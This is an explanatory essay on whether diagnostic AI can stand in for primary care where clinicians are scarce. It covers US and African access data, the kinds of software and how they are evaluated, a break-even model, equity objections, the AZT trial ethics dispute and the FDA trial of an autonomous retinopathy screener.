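# AI diagnosis as a substitute for primary care where access is scarce

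## Primary care, its scarcity, and what diagnostic AI does in it

Primary care is the first and continuing point of contact between people and a health system. In rich countries it usually means a family doctor, general internist, paediatrician or nurse practitioner. In much of Africa it means a nurse, or a clinical officer with a three-year diploma. Diagnostic AI is software that takes in a patient's symptoms, test results or images and returns a likely diagnosis, an estimate of how urgent the case is, or a treatment. Hospitals, companies and governments now offer it to people who cannot get a primary care appointment soon or at all. Whether it is a fair substitute depends on what the appointment would have done and on the baseline, which is what the patient would get without the software. The baseline might be a three-week wait for an appointment or a drug seller's guess.

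### What a visit does

A visit usually starts with the history, which covers what is wrong, when it began, what makes it worse and which medicines the patient takes. Because this is a conversation, software can conduct it through a screen, often at greater length than a clinician with a full waiting room can. The software misses signs that the patient does not think to mention but a person in the room would notice, such as breathlessness after walking down the corridor or a spouse who answers every question.

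Software cannot perform a physical examination. Zamani (2026), in *3 fixes for primary care access in the ChatGPT era*, points out that a chatbot cannot press on an abdomen or hear a heart murmur. (Zamani runs a chain of walk-in clinics, and so has an interest in patients visiting in person.) A phone camera can replace a little of the examination, such as inspecting a rash, and a home cuff can measure blood pressure.

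Software can do only part of the work of testing, prescribing and referring. It can suggest a blood test and interpret the result, but somebody has to draw the blood. It can choose a drug, but in most places the law requires a licensed person's signature. It can write a good referral letter, but the patient may still wait months to see the specialist. Follow-up suits software better, since a program can message a patient every morning about their blood sugar, provided that someone acts on a worrying reply.

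Much primary care work involves no new diagnosis. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA) tracks the supply of clinicians in the US. Its report *State of the Primary Care Workforce, 2025* cites an estimate that primary care physicians carry out 39% of preventive gynaecological and women's health visits for women aged 18 to 44. It also cites a 49% rise, over about a decade, in the share of primary care visits that dealt with mental or behavioural concerns.

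Knowing a patient over years is the primary care function that is hardest to copy and hardest to measure. Milbank Memorial Fund's *Investing in Primary Care* compared American adults who had a regular source of primary care with adults who had none. Blood pressure checks were more common among those with regular care (95.5% against 67.6%), as were mammograms (83.8% against 54.2%). Among older patients with chronic disease, each 10% rise in a score for seeing the same clinician was associated with 3 to 4% lower odds of an avoidable hospital stay. These are associations, and statistical adjustment only partly removes the differences between people who keep a regular doctor and people who don't. However, adults with chronic disease and a regular source of care had fewer hospital stays overall but no fewer for the conditions that good outpatient care is supposed to keep out of hospital, so the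 evidence here is stronger for screening than for fewer admissions.

### How scarce it is

A common claim is that 100 million Americans have no primary care doctor. NPR used it to introduce Bebinger's *Can artificial intelligence help with a primary care provider shortage?*, a report on a Massachusetts woman whom some practices offered an appointment two years away. The number comes from the National Association of Community Health Centers (NACHC), which represents federally supported clinics in poorer areas and wants more funding for them. For NACHC's *Closing the Primary Care Gap* (2023), analysts took the population of each census block, subtracted 2,000 people for every primary care clinician in private practice there, subtracted the patients of health centers, and added up the remainders. The total estimates how far local supply falls short and does not draw on a survey of who has a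 doctor. *Closing the Primary Care Gap* describes the same people first as "at risk of lacking access" and then as people who "do not have access".

Surveys that ask people where they get care give smaller numbers. *Source of Usual Health Care for Adults Age 18 and Older* (Mykyta and Weeks, 2026) reports from a large federal household survey that 90.3% of US adults in 2024 had a place they usually went when sick, so about one in ten had none. But the 90.3% includes the 8.6% of adults who named an urgent care center or a clinic in a shop and the 1.7% who named a hospital emergency room. Only 77.5% named a doctor's office or health center, and among adults under 35 only 67.7% did. Even counting the 1.5% who use veterans' facilities, roughly one adult in five has no ordinary clinic as a usual place of care.

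Milbank Memorial Fund's *The Health of US Primary Care* (2025) puts the share higher still, with more than 30% of adults lacking a usual source of care in 2022, the highest level in a decade. Milbank's own analyses use a different federal survey, the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey. The two surveys' definitions are worded almost alike, so the gap probably comes from how each survey asks its questions. One in five is a reasonable working figure, though the true share could be higher or lower.

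People who have a clinic may still be unable to get an appointment. According to federal data for 2022 reported by Medical Xpress (2024), 10.6% of adults had delayed or gone without care because they could not find an appointment when they needed one, and 12.5% because they were too busy to go.

The usual figure for the wait to see a family doctor is 23.5 days, from the *2025 Survey of Physician Appointment Wait Times* (2025) by AMN Healthcare, a staffing firm that recruits physicians. In early 2025, its researchers asked 229 family practices in 15 large metropolitan areas for their first new-patient appointment for a physical. The average wait was 69 days in Boston, 4 in New York and Miami, and under 20 in nine of the fifteen cities. The longest single wait was 207 days, in Seattle. AMN stresses that the overall average rose from 20.6 days in 2022, though it was 29.3 in 2017. The survey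 did not cover small towns or urgent complaints. Only 55% of the family practices took Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, so poor patients may wait much longer than the overall average.

The projected US shortfall of 70,610 full-time primary care physicians by 2038 also comes from HRSA. Supply would meet 80% of demand nationally and 61% outside metropolitan areas. HRSA expects almost the same number of these physicians per 100,000 people in 2038 (81.9) as in 2023 (82.1), so the gap comes more from growing demand in an aging population than from a loss of doctors. The same document projects a surplus of 72,910 nurse practitioners. They have less training than physicians, and a surplus in one place cannot fill vacancies in another, but the physician shortfall alone makes the outlook seem bleaker than HRSA's full projections do. The Association of American Medical Colleges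 projects a smaller shortage of 20,200 to 40,400 by 2036, which *The National Physician Shortage* (2025) cites alongside HRSA's earlier totals.

Today's shortage is mostly a matter of where physicians practice. HRSA counts 92 million people in areas the government has designated as short of primary care, and estimates that 15,628 more physicians in the right places would remove every designation. That calculation allows 3,500 people per physician, a much looser standard than NACHC's 2,000 per clinician. In 2023, 7.2% of US counties had no primary care physician.

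Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, against an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD, according to Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Such figures generally come from national returns that the World Health Organization (WHO) and the OECD collect and the World Bank republishes. Our World in Data, which publishes the series, warns that health workers cluster in cities, so national averages overstate how many serve rural areas. The series also includes specialists. A separate study by the GBD 2023 Human Resources for Health Collaborators (2026), *Measuring the composition and availability of human resources for health by sex*, gives similar estimates of 3.8 doctors per 10,000 people in the least developed group of countries and 36.5 in high-income ones.

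The Nigerian newspaper Leadership reported WHO figures showing that the African region has 46% of the health workers it needs, while some 943,000 trained health workers were unemployed in 2024, so part of the shortage is a lack of paid posts. Agweyu and colleagues note that, in low- and middle-income countries, 60% of deaths from treatable conditions occur among people who had already reached the health system. For these patients, the baseline for comparison with AI diagnosis is a poor-quality visit.

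### The main kinds of software

The oldest kind of diagnostic AI is the symptom checker. In a rule-based version, clinicians write the rules, such as sending a patient with a fever and a stiff neck to hospital. A probabilistic version starts from how common each disease is among people of the patient's age and sex, then raises or lowers each probability with every answer. Crushing chest pain raises the probability of a heart attack, for example, and pain that worsens when the ribs are pressed lowers it. Both versions are easy to inspect but can handle only the symptoms and diseases their makers included. Agweyu and colleagues write that rule-based tools inside clinics' electronic records have helped staff keep to guidelines, but that rigid logic and heavy data entry have limited the tools' effect.

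Image-reading software has a much narrower use. Developers show a neural network many thousands of images labelled by experts, such as photographs of the retina, and adjust the network until its output matches the labels. The finished program gives each new image a score, and the result is "refer" or "do not refer" depending on which side of a cut-off the score falls. Such a program can answer its one question very well but no others. It also needs a camera or X-ray machine and someone to operate it.

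Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, accept a complaint in the patient's own words. They can ask follow-up questions, read free-text records, and cover nearly all of medicine in one system. This flexibility also brings a risk that they will invent content that reads fluently. Agweyu and colleagues add that most training text comes from rich countries, so a model's advice may fit poorly where malaria is common and a scan is a day's travel away.

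### How much of the clinician's work the software takes over

Any of these kinds of system can be used with more or less human control over the decision. In decision support, a clinician sees the patient and makes the decision with advice from the software. Agweyu and colleagues tested this arrangement in their Kenyan trial. A clinician who has examined the patient can catch the software's mistakes, though a tired one may accept them without checking.

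Some services go a step further and have the AI interview the patient before a clinician, often on video, decides what to do. Mass General Brigham's Care Connect in Massachusetts works this way. The clinician still signs off on every case before anything happens, but starts from a software-written summary and may never learn what the software failed to ask.

Beyond that point the system is autonomous, meaning that its output takes effect before any clinician has looked at the case. In some schemes a clinician later reviews all or a sample of the decisions. This can reveal a pattern of errors and lets the clinic call a patient back, but it cannot stop a patient from taking the first wrong tablet. In other schemes no clinician looks at all, as is usually true when people ask a general chatbot a medical question. Substitution, where software does a task that a clinician would otherwise do, therefore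 comes in degrees. An AI interview replaces only the history-taking, while an autonomous prescriber also replaces the clinician's judgement.

### Sensitivity and specificity

Sensitivity and specificity measure how well a test or diagnostic program separates sick people from healthy ones. Sensitivity is the share of sick people it identifies as sick, and specificity is the share of healthy people it identifies as healthy.

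Suppose 1,000 people use a program that looks for a serious disease, and 50 of them have it. The program has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%.

| | Program flags | Program clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Healthy | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 235 | 765 | 1,000 |

Of the 235 people with a flag, only 45 are sick, about one in five. The other 190 need a further test to find out that they are well, which is a heavy load for a district with one clinic. The five sick people whom the program clears may be falsely reassured and stop looking for care. If the disease is rarer, a smaller share of the flags is right. With 10 sick people in the 1,000, the same program would flag 207 people, of whom 9 would be sick. Developers can move the cut-off to miss fewer sick people, but this causes more false alarms. The right setting depends on how much harm a missed case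 does and on whether anyone is available to see the people with flags.

### Three kinds of evidence

Most published praise for medical AI rests on written cases, or vignettes. A researcher gives the software a paragraph about an invented or past patient and checks its diagnosis against an agreed answer. These tests are cheap, repeatable and safe. Agweyu and colleagues cite comparisons in which LLMs matched or beat clinicians. But whoever wrote the vignette has already done much of the diagnostic work by choosing which facts matter. Real patients may leave out the important symptom or lead with the wrong one. Vignette scores therefore measure how well a system diagnoses from a good history, but provide little evidence of whether it can get that history from a patient.

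Measuring agreement with a physician is closer to practice because the cases are real. A doctor reviews the AI's decisions, and the developer reports how often the doctor endorsed them. Easy cases can inflate this rate. If 98 of 100 people with a cough have a virus and two have pneumonia, a program that tells everyone "virus" will agree with a careful doctor 98% of the time and miss both pneumonias. A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may also be influenced by it, and one who reads only the transcript lacks the same information the AI lacked. The agreement rate also doesn't measure whether the patients got better.

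A randomised trial can answer that. Researchers assign patients or clinicians by chance to work with or without the AI, so that the groups start out alike, and then compare what happens to the patients. The results can differ from softer measures such as expert ratings. In the Kenyan trial, experts rated the AI-assisted notes more highly, yet treatment failures did not fall significantly. Trials are slow compared with the pace at which developers replace models, and a short one will miss a cancer that surfaces a year later. The most important limit is that a trial measures only the difference between the groups it compared. Every patient in the Kenyan trial saw a clinical officer, with or without the software, so the result doesn't show how much a chatbot alone would help someone who would otherwise see nobody. Testing that would require a control group on a waiting list or with no care at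 all, and ethics committees are understandably slow to approve the latter.

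## The argument that AI is better than no visit, and the objections to it

The case for offering diagnostic AI to people who cannot see a clinician has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Many people get no timely visit.
2. Compared with what those people would otherwise get, the tool does more good than harm on average.
3. Accepting the tool does not make a better option, such as a properly staffed clinic, less likely.
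4. Therefore patients, doctors and governments should accept the tool.

The argument that AI is better than no visit does not require the software to match a doctor. A tool that errs twice as often as a good family doctor could still be an improvement for someone who has no family doctor. Shortages in the US and sub-Saharan Africa leave little doubt that many people go without a timely visit, but an app seldom checks whether a particular user has a clinic. Some users will have one and use the app because it is easier. For them the alternative is an ordinary visit, so the argument gives them no reason to switch.

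Charlotte Blease, a philosopher who researches health informatics at Uppsala University in Sweden, goes further in her book *Dr Bot* (2025). According to Dworkin's hostile review, *Dr AI will see you now*, she concludes that AI can and should replace doctors, at least in primary care. The book starts from the failings of human doctors, which Next Big Idea Club's *The A.I. Will See You Now* summarises as misdiagnosis, burnout and bias that together kill hundreds of thousands of people a year. Blease expects AI to diagnose more accurately and consistently, and she cites studies in which patients reveal more to a machine than to a person. In *AI may be better than humans at reading cancer scans*, a newspaper article on Ireland's health reforms, Blease (2024) told people who feel that using chatbots is "cheating" on the mission of good care that it might be time "to rethink what 'cheating' means".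 Some doctors agree with her. The reviewer in BJGP Life's *Book review*, written for British family doctors, hoped that generative AI would make medicine "more able, amiable, and accessible".

If Blease is right, AI would be a fair substitute for everybody, and areas without doctors would just be a sensible place to start. Dworkin, an anaesthesiologist, replies that software lacks judgement. He describes a patient who denied taking cocaine before an operation. Dworkin suspected a lie and told the patient that lying would be fatal, and the patient confessed. He argues that an AI would not have suspected the lie or been bold enough to confront the patient. This is a fair objection to replacing good doctors, but it has little force against offering software to people who have no doctor, since they already have nobody to question their account.

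### Poor care compared with no care

Poor care can leave a patient worse off than no care, and not only through false reassurance. A healthy person may take a drug they don't need and suffer its side effects. Patients also often pay for care themselves. *High-quality health systems in the Sustainable Development Goals era* (Kruk, Gage and colleagues, 2018) cites an estimate that 808 million people in 2010 spent more than a tenth of their household's consumption on health care. A false alarm from a free app can lead to that kind of spending.

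*High-quality health systems* is the report of the Lancet Global Health Commission, a group of 30 academics, policymakers and health system experts from 18 countries. Its best-known finding compares deaths from poor care with deaths from not using care. Kruk, Gage and colleagues (2018) give the full calculation in a companion paper, *Mortality due to low-quality health systems in the universal health coverage era*. They estimated that 8.6 million people in 137 low- and middle-income countries died in 2016 of conditions they would have survived with good health care. About 5.0 million had used the health system and received poor care, and 3.6 million had not used it. The commission rounds this to 60% and 40%, the split that the Kenyan researchers quoted in describing who dies of treatable disease.

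For 61 conditions, Kruk and colleagues compared each country's case fatality, the share of people with a disease who die of it, with the average in 23 rich countries with strong health systems. They first removed the cases that public health measures could have prevented, then split the excess deaths between users and non-users of care. Suppose 1,000 people in a country have a disease that kills 10% of those who have it there and 2% in the rich countries. Good care for everyone would have cut the deaths from 100 to 20, so 80 deaths count as amenable to care. Suppose also that 700 of the 1,000 people sought care. Nobody had recorded the death rate among the other 300, so the researchers assumed a high one, the rate that a quarter of the countries in the region exceed. If that rate is 12%, then 36 of the non-users died, and 6 would have died with good care. The researchers would therefore attribute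 30 of the 80 deaths to unused care and the other 50 to poor care.

In this example, 64 of the 700 users died, about 9%, compared with 12% of the non-users. The users still did better because the method never gives non-users a death rate below the country's average. The 5.0 million are people who would have survived with rich-country care, and the study cannot show that poor care is worse than none.

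Getting people into a health facility seems to achieve much less when the staff there aren't competent. Janani Suraksha Yojana, a large Indian programme, pays women to give birth in a health facility. Coverage rose for more than 50 million women, but the survival of mothers and newborns did not measurably improve. Many of the births took place in primary care centres whose staff lacked the skills to handle complications. A chatbot could likewise widen access without measurably improving people's health.

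The balance between poor care and unused care also varies by place and disease. Unused care accounted for 56% of the amenable deaths in western sub-Saharan Africa. Across all the countries, it accounted for 89% of those from cancer and 85% of those from mental and neurological disorders. These look like the best openings for a tool that reaches people who never see a clinician, although software cannot provide cancer surgery. The figures for cancer and mental health are also among the least certain, and Kruk and colleagues call them provisional because they had little data on who used care. The overall ranking is more reliable, since poor care remained the larger cause of death in every variation they tried. When they used four strong middle-income countries as the benchmark instead of rich ones, the estimates fell to 3.2 million deaths from poor care and 2.4 million from unused care.

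They also had to decide who counts as a user. They held the health system responsible for keeping patients after their first visit, so they counted a person who came once and then stopped coming as a victim of poor care. If an AI tool counted as part of the health system, the same rule would cover a person who never found a doctor after the tool correctly told them to see one.

Patients' opinions are a poor guide to whether care helps. In a study of 23 Nigerian clinics that the commission describes, staff had identified only three of the 218 women who screened positive for depression around childbirth, yet 98% of the women using the clinics said they were satisfied. Kruk and colleagues explain that people who have never received good care expect little from it. High satisfaction with an AI service in such a place would therefore be weak evidence that it helps patients.

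### An illustrative break-even calculation

The following numbers are invented to show what decides whether a tool helps. Suppose 1,000 people have the same symptom and 20 of them are seriously ill. Without the tool, 30% of the seriously ill reach treatment, which is 6 people. A health service then offers everyone a tool that flags 80% of the seriously ill, or 16 people. The other 4 are told they need no care, and only 10% of them reach treatment, an average of 0.4 people. Whether the tool helps then depends on how many of the 16 flagged people get treated.

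| Share of flagged sick people who reach treatment | Flagged and treated | Reassured but treated anyway | Total treated with the tool | Total treated without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.2 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 6 |
| 30% | 4.8 | 0.4 | 5.2 | 6 |
| 35% | 5.6 | 0.4 | 6.0 | 6 |
| 70% | 11.2 | 0.4 | 11.6 | 6 |

The tool breaks even when 35% of the flagged people reach treatment. At 70% it nearly doubles the number treated, from 6 to about 12. In general, call the tool's sensitivity *s*, the share of sick people treated without the tool *b*, the share of flagged sick people treated *f*, and the share of reassured sick people treated *r*. The tool helps when

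*s* × *f* + (1 − *s*) × *r* > *b*.

Solving for *f* gives a break-even point of (*b* − (1 − *s*) × *r*) / *s*, which here is (0.30 − 0.02) / 0.80 = 0.35.

At 30%, the flagged people reach treatment as often as they would have without the tool. The only change is that the tool has falsely reassured four sick people, so it does net harm. To do net good, a tool that only gives advice must therefore make flagged people more likely to get treated, and in a district whose one clinic is a day's travel away, telling them to see a doctor today may not do that. The shortage that makes the tool attractive also limits how much good its advice can do. A service that books the appointment, pays the bus fare or supplies the medicine has a much better chance of getting people treated.

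Whether the tool helps depends on how many sick people would reach treatment without it, as well as on the software. Suppose 60% would, and false reassurance again cuts a person's chance to a third, here 20%. The share of flagged people who must reach treatment for the program to break even then rises to 70%. If only 5% would reach treatment without the tool, the break-even share is about 6%. The same program could therefore be a clear gain in a rural district with little care and a clear loss in a city where patients have a clinic nearby.

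With a specificity of 90%, the tool also flags 98 of the 980 healthy people, so it tells 114 people in all to seek care, and about one in seven of them is sick. Whether this burdens the clinic depends on how many of the healthy people used to come in with the symptom. If 30% did, that was 294 visits, and the tool has reduced the clinic's workload. If almost none could get there, the 98 are new visitors who may take appointments from sicker people, and the table overstates the benefit.

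Even a tool that nearly doubles the number treated makes some people worse off. For every 1,000 users, it misses four sick people. On average, 1.2 of those four would have reached treatment without the tool, but only 0.4 do with it, a loss of 0.8 people. Before using the tool, everyone with the symptom has a better chance with it than without it, and nobody can tell who will be made worse off. Vaccines pose the same problem on a smaller scale, and some countries compensate the few people they injure. An argument that AI is better than nothing, if it considers only averages, doesn't settle who is accountable to a patient wrongly given the all-clear.

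### Whether a stopgap becomes permanent

The premise that the tool doesn't crowd out something better is a prediction about politics and budgets. Entrenchment, in which a stopgap becomes permanent because it relieves the pressure to provide clinicians, could happen through public opinion. Voters who cannot get an appointment complain to their representatives, but they may complain less if they can get immediate answers from their phones, even poor ones. The satisfied patients in the Nigerian clinics make this easy to believe.

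It could also happen through official statistics. The commission warns that common indicators, such as the share of births with a skilled attendant, count contacts without measuring quality and can lead to "false complacency". A ministry that counts a chatbot session as a consultation could report rising coverage every year without hiring anyone. Payment is another way it could happen. Amirfar (2026), in *I Hope You Are Doing Well*, writes as an administrator of a Brooklyn hospital that serves mostly poor patients. He expects insurers to promote cheaper ways of getting care through AI as the supporting evidence grows.

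Supporters of the tool reply that critics need to show a clinician would otherwise have come. HRSA expects rural America to be well short of primary care physicians even in 2038. If no doctor is going to move to a county for a decade, refusing the tool to keep up pressure for clinicians means using sick people as leverage in a campaign that may fail. The tool could even increase that pressure, because a woman who learns from an app that she probably has diabetes has something specific to ask her health service for. The tool could plausibly have either effect, and finding out which would take years of staffing and budget figures from places with and without it, not a trial lasting a few months.

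A related objection is that "no visit" is partly a result of policy. Governments decide how many doctors and nurses to train, what public insurance pays and whether a rural clinic stays open. Part of Africa's shortage of health workers, for example, is a lack of paid posts for people already trained. The commission calls the move to good health systems "primarily a political, not technical, decision". On this view, the argument treats the lack of access as fixed when the people making the argument may be able to change it. A government that cuts rural health funding and then offers AI to the same counties can claim credit for partly repairing damage it caused.

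The strength of the argument that AI is better than no visit depends on who is making it. A patient with chest pain at night cannot open a clinic, and neither can a small charity, so for them the lack of a visit is fixed. A government should compare the AI tool with everything else it could buy for the money, including nurses, transport and higher pay for rural posts. It may still choose the tool, but the current lack of care does not settle the choice, because the government is partly responsible for it.

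People who agree that AI will produce two-tier care disagree about who will be in which tier. Dworkin reports that Blease expects the wealthy to enjoy AI medicine while the poor get stuck with human doctors, but Dworkin predicts the reverse. Amirfar expects poor patients to be the last to benefit again. He notes that small American hospitals trailed large ones by more than 34 percentage points in adopting comprehensive electronic records, and that patients from low-income areas were less likely to complete a remote visit early in the Covid-19 pandemic. This evidence mostly concerns technology that helps clinicians, which goes first to the places that can afford it. The most obvious customers for technology that replaces clinicians are in places where clinicians are missing or too expensive. So poor patients could get AI instead of a doctor, and an older, cheaper AI than everyone else gets.

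### Whether an unequal standard wrongs people

Even if the tool helps on average and doesn't delay better care, a fairness objection remains. If a health system gives people in one town a software consultation and people in another a doctor, it seems to treat the first group as worth less, even if that group is healthier than before. Goodridge and Blackstock object to AI-based care for low-income patients on similar grounds in an op-ed about the Californian company Akido Labs. The objection is strongest where the state provides or pays for the care, because governments owe it to their citizens to treat them as equals. The patient's consent does not answer the objection, since a person with only one option can hardly turn it down.

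The standard reply is the levelling-down objection, which the philosopher Derek Parfit named. If inequality is bad in itself, then replacing the second town's doctor with the same software would be an improvement in at least one respect, although it would help nobody and harm many. Most people find that absurd. Applied to AI, the objection is that withholding a useful tool from people without doctors, so that nobody gets a lower standard of care than anyone else, makes the worst-off worse off.

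One answer is that equality is only one value among several. Someone can think that levelling down improves equality and still reject it because it makes everything else worse. This answer accepts that people should be given the tool. Another answer locates the wrong in the relationship between the provider and the patients, because an institution with the means to treat both towns properly chooses to treat only one. On this view, the institution should provide a doctor or explain why it cannot, but it need not take away anyone else's doctor or withhold the tool in the meantime.

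Defenders of partial help also argue that if a company is permitted to do nothing for a poor town, it seems odd to condemn it for doing something useful that falls short of providing a doctor. This argument works for a company but not for a body that had a duty to provide care, because that body was never permitted to do nothing. The fairness objection is therefore much stronger against a public insurer than against a free app.

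People have argued before in research ethics that refusing help on grounds of equality harms those it is meant to protect. *The Politics of Risk* describes the dispute over a Baltimore study of cheaper ways to reduce lead paint in poor families' homes. Maryland's highest court compared the study to the Tuskegee syphilis study. Its defenders answered that leaving disadvantaged people without achievable but less than ideal improvements would do greater harm. They pointed to the trials of short-course AZT in poor countries, which are the closest precedent for the argument about AI.

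### The dispute over AZT trials

In 1994 researchers in the US and France showed that a long course of the HIV drug AZT (zidovudine) made infected mothers much less likely to pass the virus to their babies. The women took it for weeks before the birth and during labour, and their babies took it for six weeks afterwards. Few poor countries could afford this regimen or had the clinics to deliver it. At least fifteen trials, most paid for by the US government, then set out to test cheaper alternatives in sub-Saharan Africa and Thailand. Nearly all compared a shorter course with a placebo.

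In September 1997 Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe of Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the researchers running these trials were withholding a drug already known to work. The journal's executive editor, Marcia Angell, supported them in an accompanying editorial, *The Ethics of Clinical Research in the Third World*. She argued that a control group must get the best known treatment, as the Declaration of Helsinki then required, rather than the usual local care. She warned that replacing "best" with "local" would allow rich countries to run studies on poor people that they could never run at home. She compared the trials to the Tuskegee study, in which US government doctors watched 412 poor Black men with syphilis go untreated from 1932 to 1972. Defenders of that study had also said that the men would probably not have been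 treated anyway.

Varmus and Satcher (1997), who headed the two US agencies that sponsored the trials, replied in *Ethical complexities of conducting research in developing countries* that a trial must look for a treatment from which the local population could realistically benefit. The long course cost more than these countries could pay, and nobody had shown that it worked in their conditions. A placebo group would give a definite answer on whether the short course was safe and effective there. The Wilson Quarterly's *Tuskegee Redux?* also reports their arguments that the long course needed medical monitoring beyond the capacity of these countries, and that placebo trials spared more infants by giving a faster answer.

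The trials gave each side some support. *Clinical trials in developing countries* (1998) reports that the short course cut transmission by 51% in the Thai placebo trial, after which researchers stopped giving placebos. The placebo design had produced a quick, clear result. In 2000, a team led by Marc Lallemant of Harvard reported a trial without a placebo group, which Angell mentions the National Institutes of Health had pressed him to include. The team assigned 1,437 Thai women to four combinations of longer and shorter treatment for mother and baby. According to Public Citizen's *New England Journal of Medicine Study Proves Mother-Infant HIV Prevention Trials* (2000), 10.5% of the babies in the arm with the shortest treatment were infected, and the researchers closed that arm early. Rates in the other three arms ranged from 4.7% to 8.6%, too close to distinguish statistically.

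Public Citizen took this as proof that the placebos had been unnecessary, since even the shortest course did much better than placebo groups had done in other studies. Trials have their own control groups to avoid comparing patients across studies in this way. But the gap was large, and Lallemant's trial also showed which part of the treatment mattered most, which a simple placebo comparison could not do.

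Both sides wanted African and Thai women to have an affordable second-best treatment if it worked, rather than nothing until their governments could afford the long course. They disagreed about what researchers owed the women already in their care. For AI, the dispute therefore supports using the local baseline to decide which remedies are worth pursuing. It gives much less support to using that baseline as an excuse for withholding a better remedy from people one has undertaken to look after.

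Angell, discussing a tuberculosis study in Uganda, thought that a placebo group might have been justifiable because doctors were unsure whether preventive treatment helped people with HIV, but not merely because Ugandans usually got no such treatment. By her reasoning, a trial may compare patients with and without an AI tool, since real doubt exists about whether such tools help, but the patients without the tool should still get the best known care, an ordinary visit. Such a trial, like the Kenyan one, would not test whether AI is better than no care at all.

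In 2000 the World Medical Association revised the Declaration of Helsinki to require that new treatments be tested against the best current method. According to *Microbicides Development Programme*, later guidelines from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, the US National Bioethics Advisory Commission, UNAIDS and others contradicted this requirement. A note of clarification in 2002 allowed placebos in more cases. In *Ethical principles and placebo-controlled trials*, Skierka and Michels (2018) still found researchers divided into two camps, each demanding changes in its favour.

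The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (1964, last revised in October 2024) requires researchers to test a new intervention against the best proven one. It allows a placebo or no treatment where no proven intervention exists. It also allows them for compelling and scientifically sound methodological reasons, if participants face no additional risk of serious or irreversible harm from missing the best proven care. It makes no exception for poverty or for care being unavailable locally. Under this rule, a trial that gave people with chest pain either a chatbot or no care would be hard to defend, while a similar trial for acne would be much easier to defend. The Declaration covers only research, so the rule would not apply to a company that launched the same chatbot as an ordinary product and collected no data on what happened to users.

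The AZT trials also bear on the worry that a second-best option will become entrenched. In a later reply to defenders of the trials, Public Citizen wrote that the greatest cause of unnecessary infant infections was the failure of local governments and sponsoring countries to provide the short course. South Africa had not funded a pilot programme, despite the good results. So the critics came to see delay in using the second-best treatment as a bigger danger than settling for it. This is one example, and AI diagnosis might give someone an excuse to close a clinic, which a short course of pills does not.

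### What a minimum standard would require

The commission takes a position between accepting any care that is better than none and insisting on equal care immediately. Kruk and colleagues reject the old assumption that poor access for everyone is better than good access for some. They accept cheaper methods where money is short, such as checking the cervix for cancer with vinegar, which costs less than a laboratory smear. But they want each country to guarantee a minimum, defined as quality "sufficient to consistently produce a health benefit", with respectful treatment and a clear statement of what each clinic is competent to do. Because this is only a minimum, the levelling-down objection doesn't apply. An AI tool that left fewer sick people in treatment, like the one in the table's first two rows, would fall below the minimum no matter how few doctors the district had.

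WHO's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024) applies similar thinking to large multimodal models, which are LLMs that can also handle inputs such as images. WHO asks governments to have a regulator assess and approve models meant for health care, and to require independent audits after release, with results broken down by groups such as age, race and disability. It also asks for laws that hold these tools to ethical and human rights standards "irrespective of the risk or benefit" of the technology, as quoted by the UN Innovation Network. On this approach, a tool that is better than no care must still respect privacy and dignity.

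Adam (2024), in *Medical AI could be ‘dangerous’ for poorer nations, WHO warns*, reported WHO's particular concern about lower-income countries. The radiology news site AuntMinnie described one of WHO's examples, in which a health ministry asks a model to summarise how to treat a disease and gets an approach suited only to a rich country. This directly affects the premise that AI would benefit people who lack access to care, because a tool may be less sensitive, and its advice less useful, for them than for the people its makers tested it on.

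Amirfar proposes that any AI diagnostic tool US insurers approve for privately insured patients be equally available to people on Medicaid, and that vendors show before deployment that their software performs equally well across race, language and insurance status. These rules would stop poor patients from getting a worse AI than everyone else, but poor patients could still get AI where others get a doctor. Preventing that would require guaranteed access to a human clinician for anyone who asks, and the state would have to pay for it in the places where clinicians are scarcest.

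## Diabetic eye disease and tuberculosis: software that reads scans without a specialist

Health authorities have already accepted software in place of a scarce specialist for two narrow tasks. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised a program that checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. In 2021 WHO recommended software as an alternative to human readers of chest X-rays for tuberculosis. Both authorities first measured the software against a more reliable test, rather than accepting it merely because many patients had nothing better.

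### From photograph to result

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels at the back of the eye. This condition, diabetic retinopathy, is the main cause of blindness among working-age Americans. Treatment works best early, when patients often have no symptoms, so people with diabetes are supposed to have regular eye exams. According to Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, fewer than half keep to the schedule. Most of the rest do see someone about their diabetes but miss the second appointment with an eye specialist, so the software should be compared with a referral that many patients never take up.

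The program, first sold as IDx-DR and now as LumineticsCore, is used during an ordinary clinic visit. A staff member takes two photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic nerve and one on the fovea, the spot of sharpest vision. An algorithm checks within seconds whether the pictures are in focus, well exposed and show the right area. If not, the operator tries again, and after three failed attempts uses drops to widen the pupils. Separate detectors then look for tiny bulges in the blood vessels, small bleeds and fatty deposits, which are the typical signs of damage. Another algorithm combines their scores into one result.

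Within about a minute, the system reports to the clinic that the patient has disease and needs a specialist, that the patient should be retested in 12 months, or that the pictures are not good enough. "Disease" means retinopathy that is more than mild, or swelling at the centre of the retina. The system is autonomous, meaning that no clinician looks at the pictures before the patient gets the result.

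### The trial behind the FDA's authorisation

In the first half of 2017, Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 adults with diabetes but no diagnosis of retinopathy at ten US primary care sites. The camera operators had never photographed an eye before and had four hours of training. Certified photographers then took wider, three-dimensional pictures of the same eyes and a scan of the retina's thickness. Expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded these without knowing the software's result, and their grades served as the reference standard.

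The researchers set the thresholds in advance, with advice from the FDA. To succeed, the trial had to rule out a sensitivity of 75% or less and a specificity of 77.5% or less. The target values were 85% and 82.5%, respectively. The software's maker paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the program and blocked the company's access to it until the data were final.

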